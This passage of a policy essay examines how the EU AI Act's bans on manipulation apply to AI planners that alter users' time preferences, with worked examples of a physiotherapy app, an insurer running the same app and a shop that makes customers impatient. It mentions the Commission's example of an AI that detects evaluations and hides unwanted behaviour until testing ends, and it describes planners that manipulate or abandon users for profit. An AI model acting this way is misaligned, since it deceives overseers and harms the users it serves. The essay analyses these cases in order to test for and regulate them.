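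The European Commission and national authorities began a further stage of enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Since then, the Commission can evaluate developers' models, restrict the models' access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

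The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, left both bans on harmful influence unchanged. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which could affect a therapy app that counts as a medical device. It also prohibited AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These prohibitions took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An inspector can look at the outputs they name, but to prove manipulation, an authority has to show how a system affected someone's decision.

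### Testing for manipulation

A developer can break the ban on manipulation without meaning to. The Commission notes that an AI may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate it more highly when it uses them. If the manipulation is incidental, the developer has a defence only if it took suitable measures against harms that were reasonably likely. The Commission encourages developers to explain how a system works and what its limits are, give users control over it, and follow industry standards. For example, a therapy app could usefully tell patients that an exercise is meant to make the future count for more in their choices, instead of just calling it "a relaxing visualisation".

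The developer also has to test the system, and a small test can miss the users who are susceptible to manipulation. If only 2% of users are susceptible, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a developer would need 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one. Testers should therefore recruit people who are likely to be susceptible and report their results separately. Under the law, authorities normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets, but they can examine its effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

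A system may also behave differently during a test. One of the Commission's examples of deception is an AI that learns to recognise an evaluation, stops its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Testers could compare the interventions a planner chose during the evaluation with those in its ordinary logs for patients in the same state. They could also measure discounting, burden and desire for the goal in a random sample of ordinary users and in a control group, which could reveal effects that the planner's own labels do not record.

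### An app the patient chose

Suppose a patient installs a physiotherapy app, names a healed shoulder as the goal and agrees to exercises that make the future feel closer. This is close to the Commission's example of rehabilitation with explicit consent, and easier to defend because the patient can see what the app is doing. The ban could still apply if the app exploited the patient's determination and pushed them to train through an injury. In a similar Commission example, a well-being chatbot leads users to exercise excessively without rest, and someone has a heart attack.

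In the planner's model, an exercise that gets the patient to pursue the goal leaves them worse off as judged by their original γ, so their consent does not fit the model. A patient who consents anyway must care about something the model leaves out. In Kanwal and Tran's terms, a value or a commitment has overruled a short-term want. The developer can respect that choice by letting the patient see each intervention and switch it off.

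Consent also needs renewing. The app should ask on a day without an intervention, after the effects of earlier ones have faded, because continuing looks better to the patient when the app has raised γ to 0.7 than it does at 0.5.

### The same app run by an insurer

An insurer could offer the same app with the same exercises and still make different decisions, because its rewards are different. Suppose it gains 10 when a patient recovers and saves 6 when a patient quits, since it no longer pays for their treatment. Each intervention costs it 1. The insurer gains more by helping a patient who needs three interventions, because 10 − 3 = 7 is more than 6, but it gains more if a patient who needs five quits, because 10 − 5 = 5 is less than 6. A planner that lost 2 whenever a patient quit would help both patients.

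The second patient's log would contain no manipulation, only a period in which the app did nothing. Article 5 concerns techniques that distort behaviour, so it probably does not cover an insurer withholding help. A fixed goal, an approved list and a cost per intervention would not reveal the problem either. Kanwal and Tran's comparison could reveal it if the baseline were the app as an independent clinic would run it, because the patient's γ would be lower under the insurer's policy than under that baseline.

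The ban on manipulation becomes relevant if the insurer's app actively encourages patients to quit, for example with misleading messages that play down the benefits of continuing, and some permanently lose shoulder movement. If the app singled out patients in debt, the ban on exploitation might apply instead. An injured shoulder would not necessarily count as a disability, which the Commission describes as a long-term impairment.

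Consent is also weaker when a patient must pay a higher premium to refuse the app than when they choose to download it. A contract could require the insurer to let the patient and their physiotherapist set the goal, to disclose what the planner is rewarded for, and to charge the same premium to patients who decline the app.

### A shop that makes customers impatient

Suppose a shop's planner can lower a customer's γ. The customer values a coat at 120 and can buy it now for 100 or in a sale two weeks later for 70. At a weekly γ of 0.8, waiting is worth 0.64 × 50 = 32 and buying now is worth 20, so the customer waits. If the planner lowers γ to 0.6 for the afternoon, waiting is worth only 18, so the customer buys now and pays 30 more.

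Several of the internal limits would allow this. The effect fades by the evening, although the customer has still paid for the coat. The customer may like the coat and endorse the purchase. The fall of 0.2 in γ lasts one step, so it satisfies both the per-step bound and the bound on the total, even though the bound on the total stopped the app from helping the patient four steps from recovery. Both bounds limit how far a parameter moves but not in which direction, so a budget large enough for useful help can also allow harm of the same size.

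The Commission's list of subliminal techniques includes one close to this case, "temporal manipulation", in which an AI alters people's sense of time and causes impatience and dependence. The Commission also classes as manipulation a system that secretly reads customers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But a listed technique is banned only if the other conditions hold, and an overpayment of 30 is unlikely to be significant harm. A million such customers would not change that, because the effect on each one would still be small. The result could be different if the shop sold expensive loans or aimed the technique at people already in debt.

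EU consumer law fits the shop better because it does not require significant harm. An unfair practice need only be likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken.

The path-specific objective, which would have switched off the therapy app, also suits the shop. If the planner must score each action as if the customer's γ were still 0.8, it will predict that the customer waits for the sale, and making them impatient won't raise the score. The shop can still compete on price or offer a better coat. Its countdown clocks might still make customers impatient as a side effect, so someone would have to measure whether they do.
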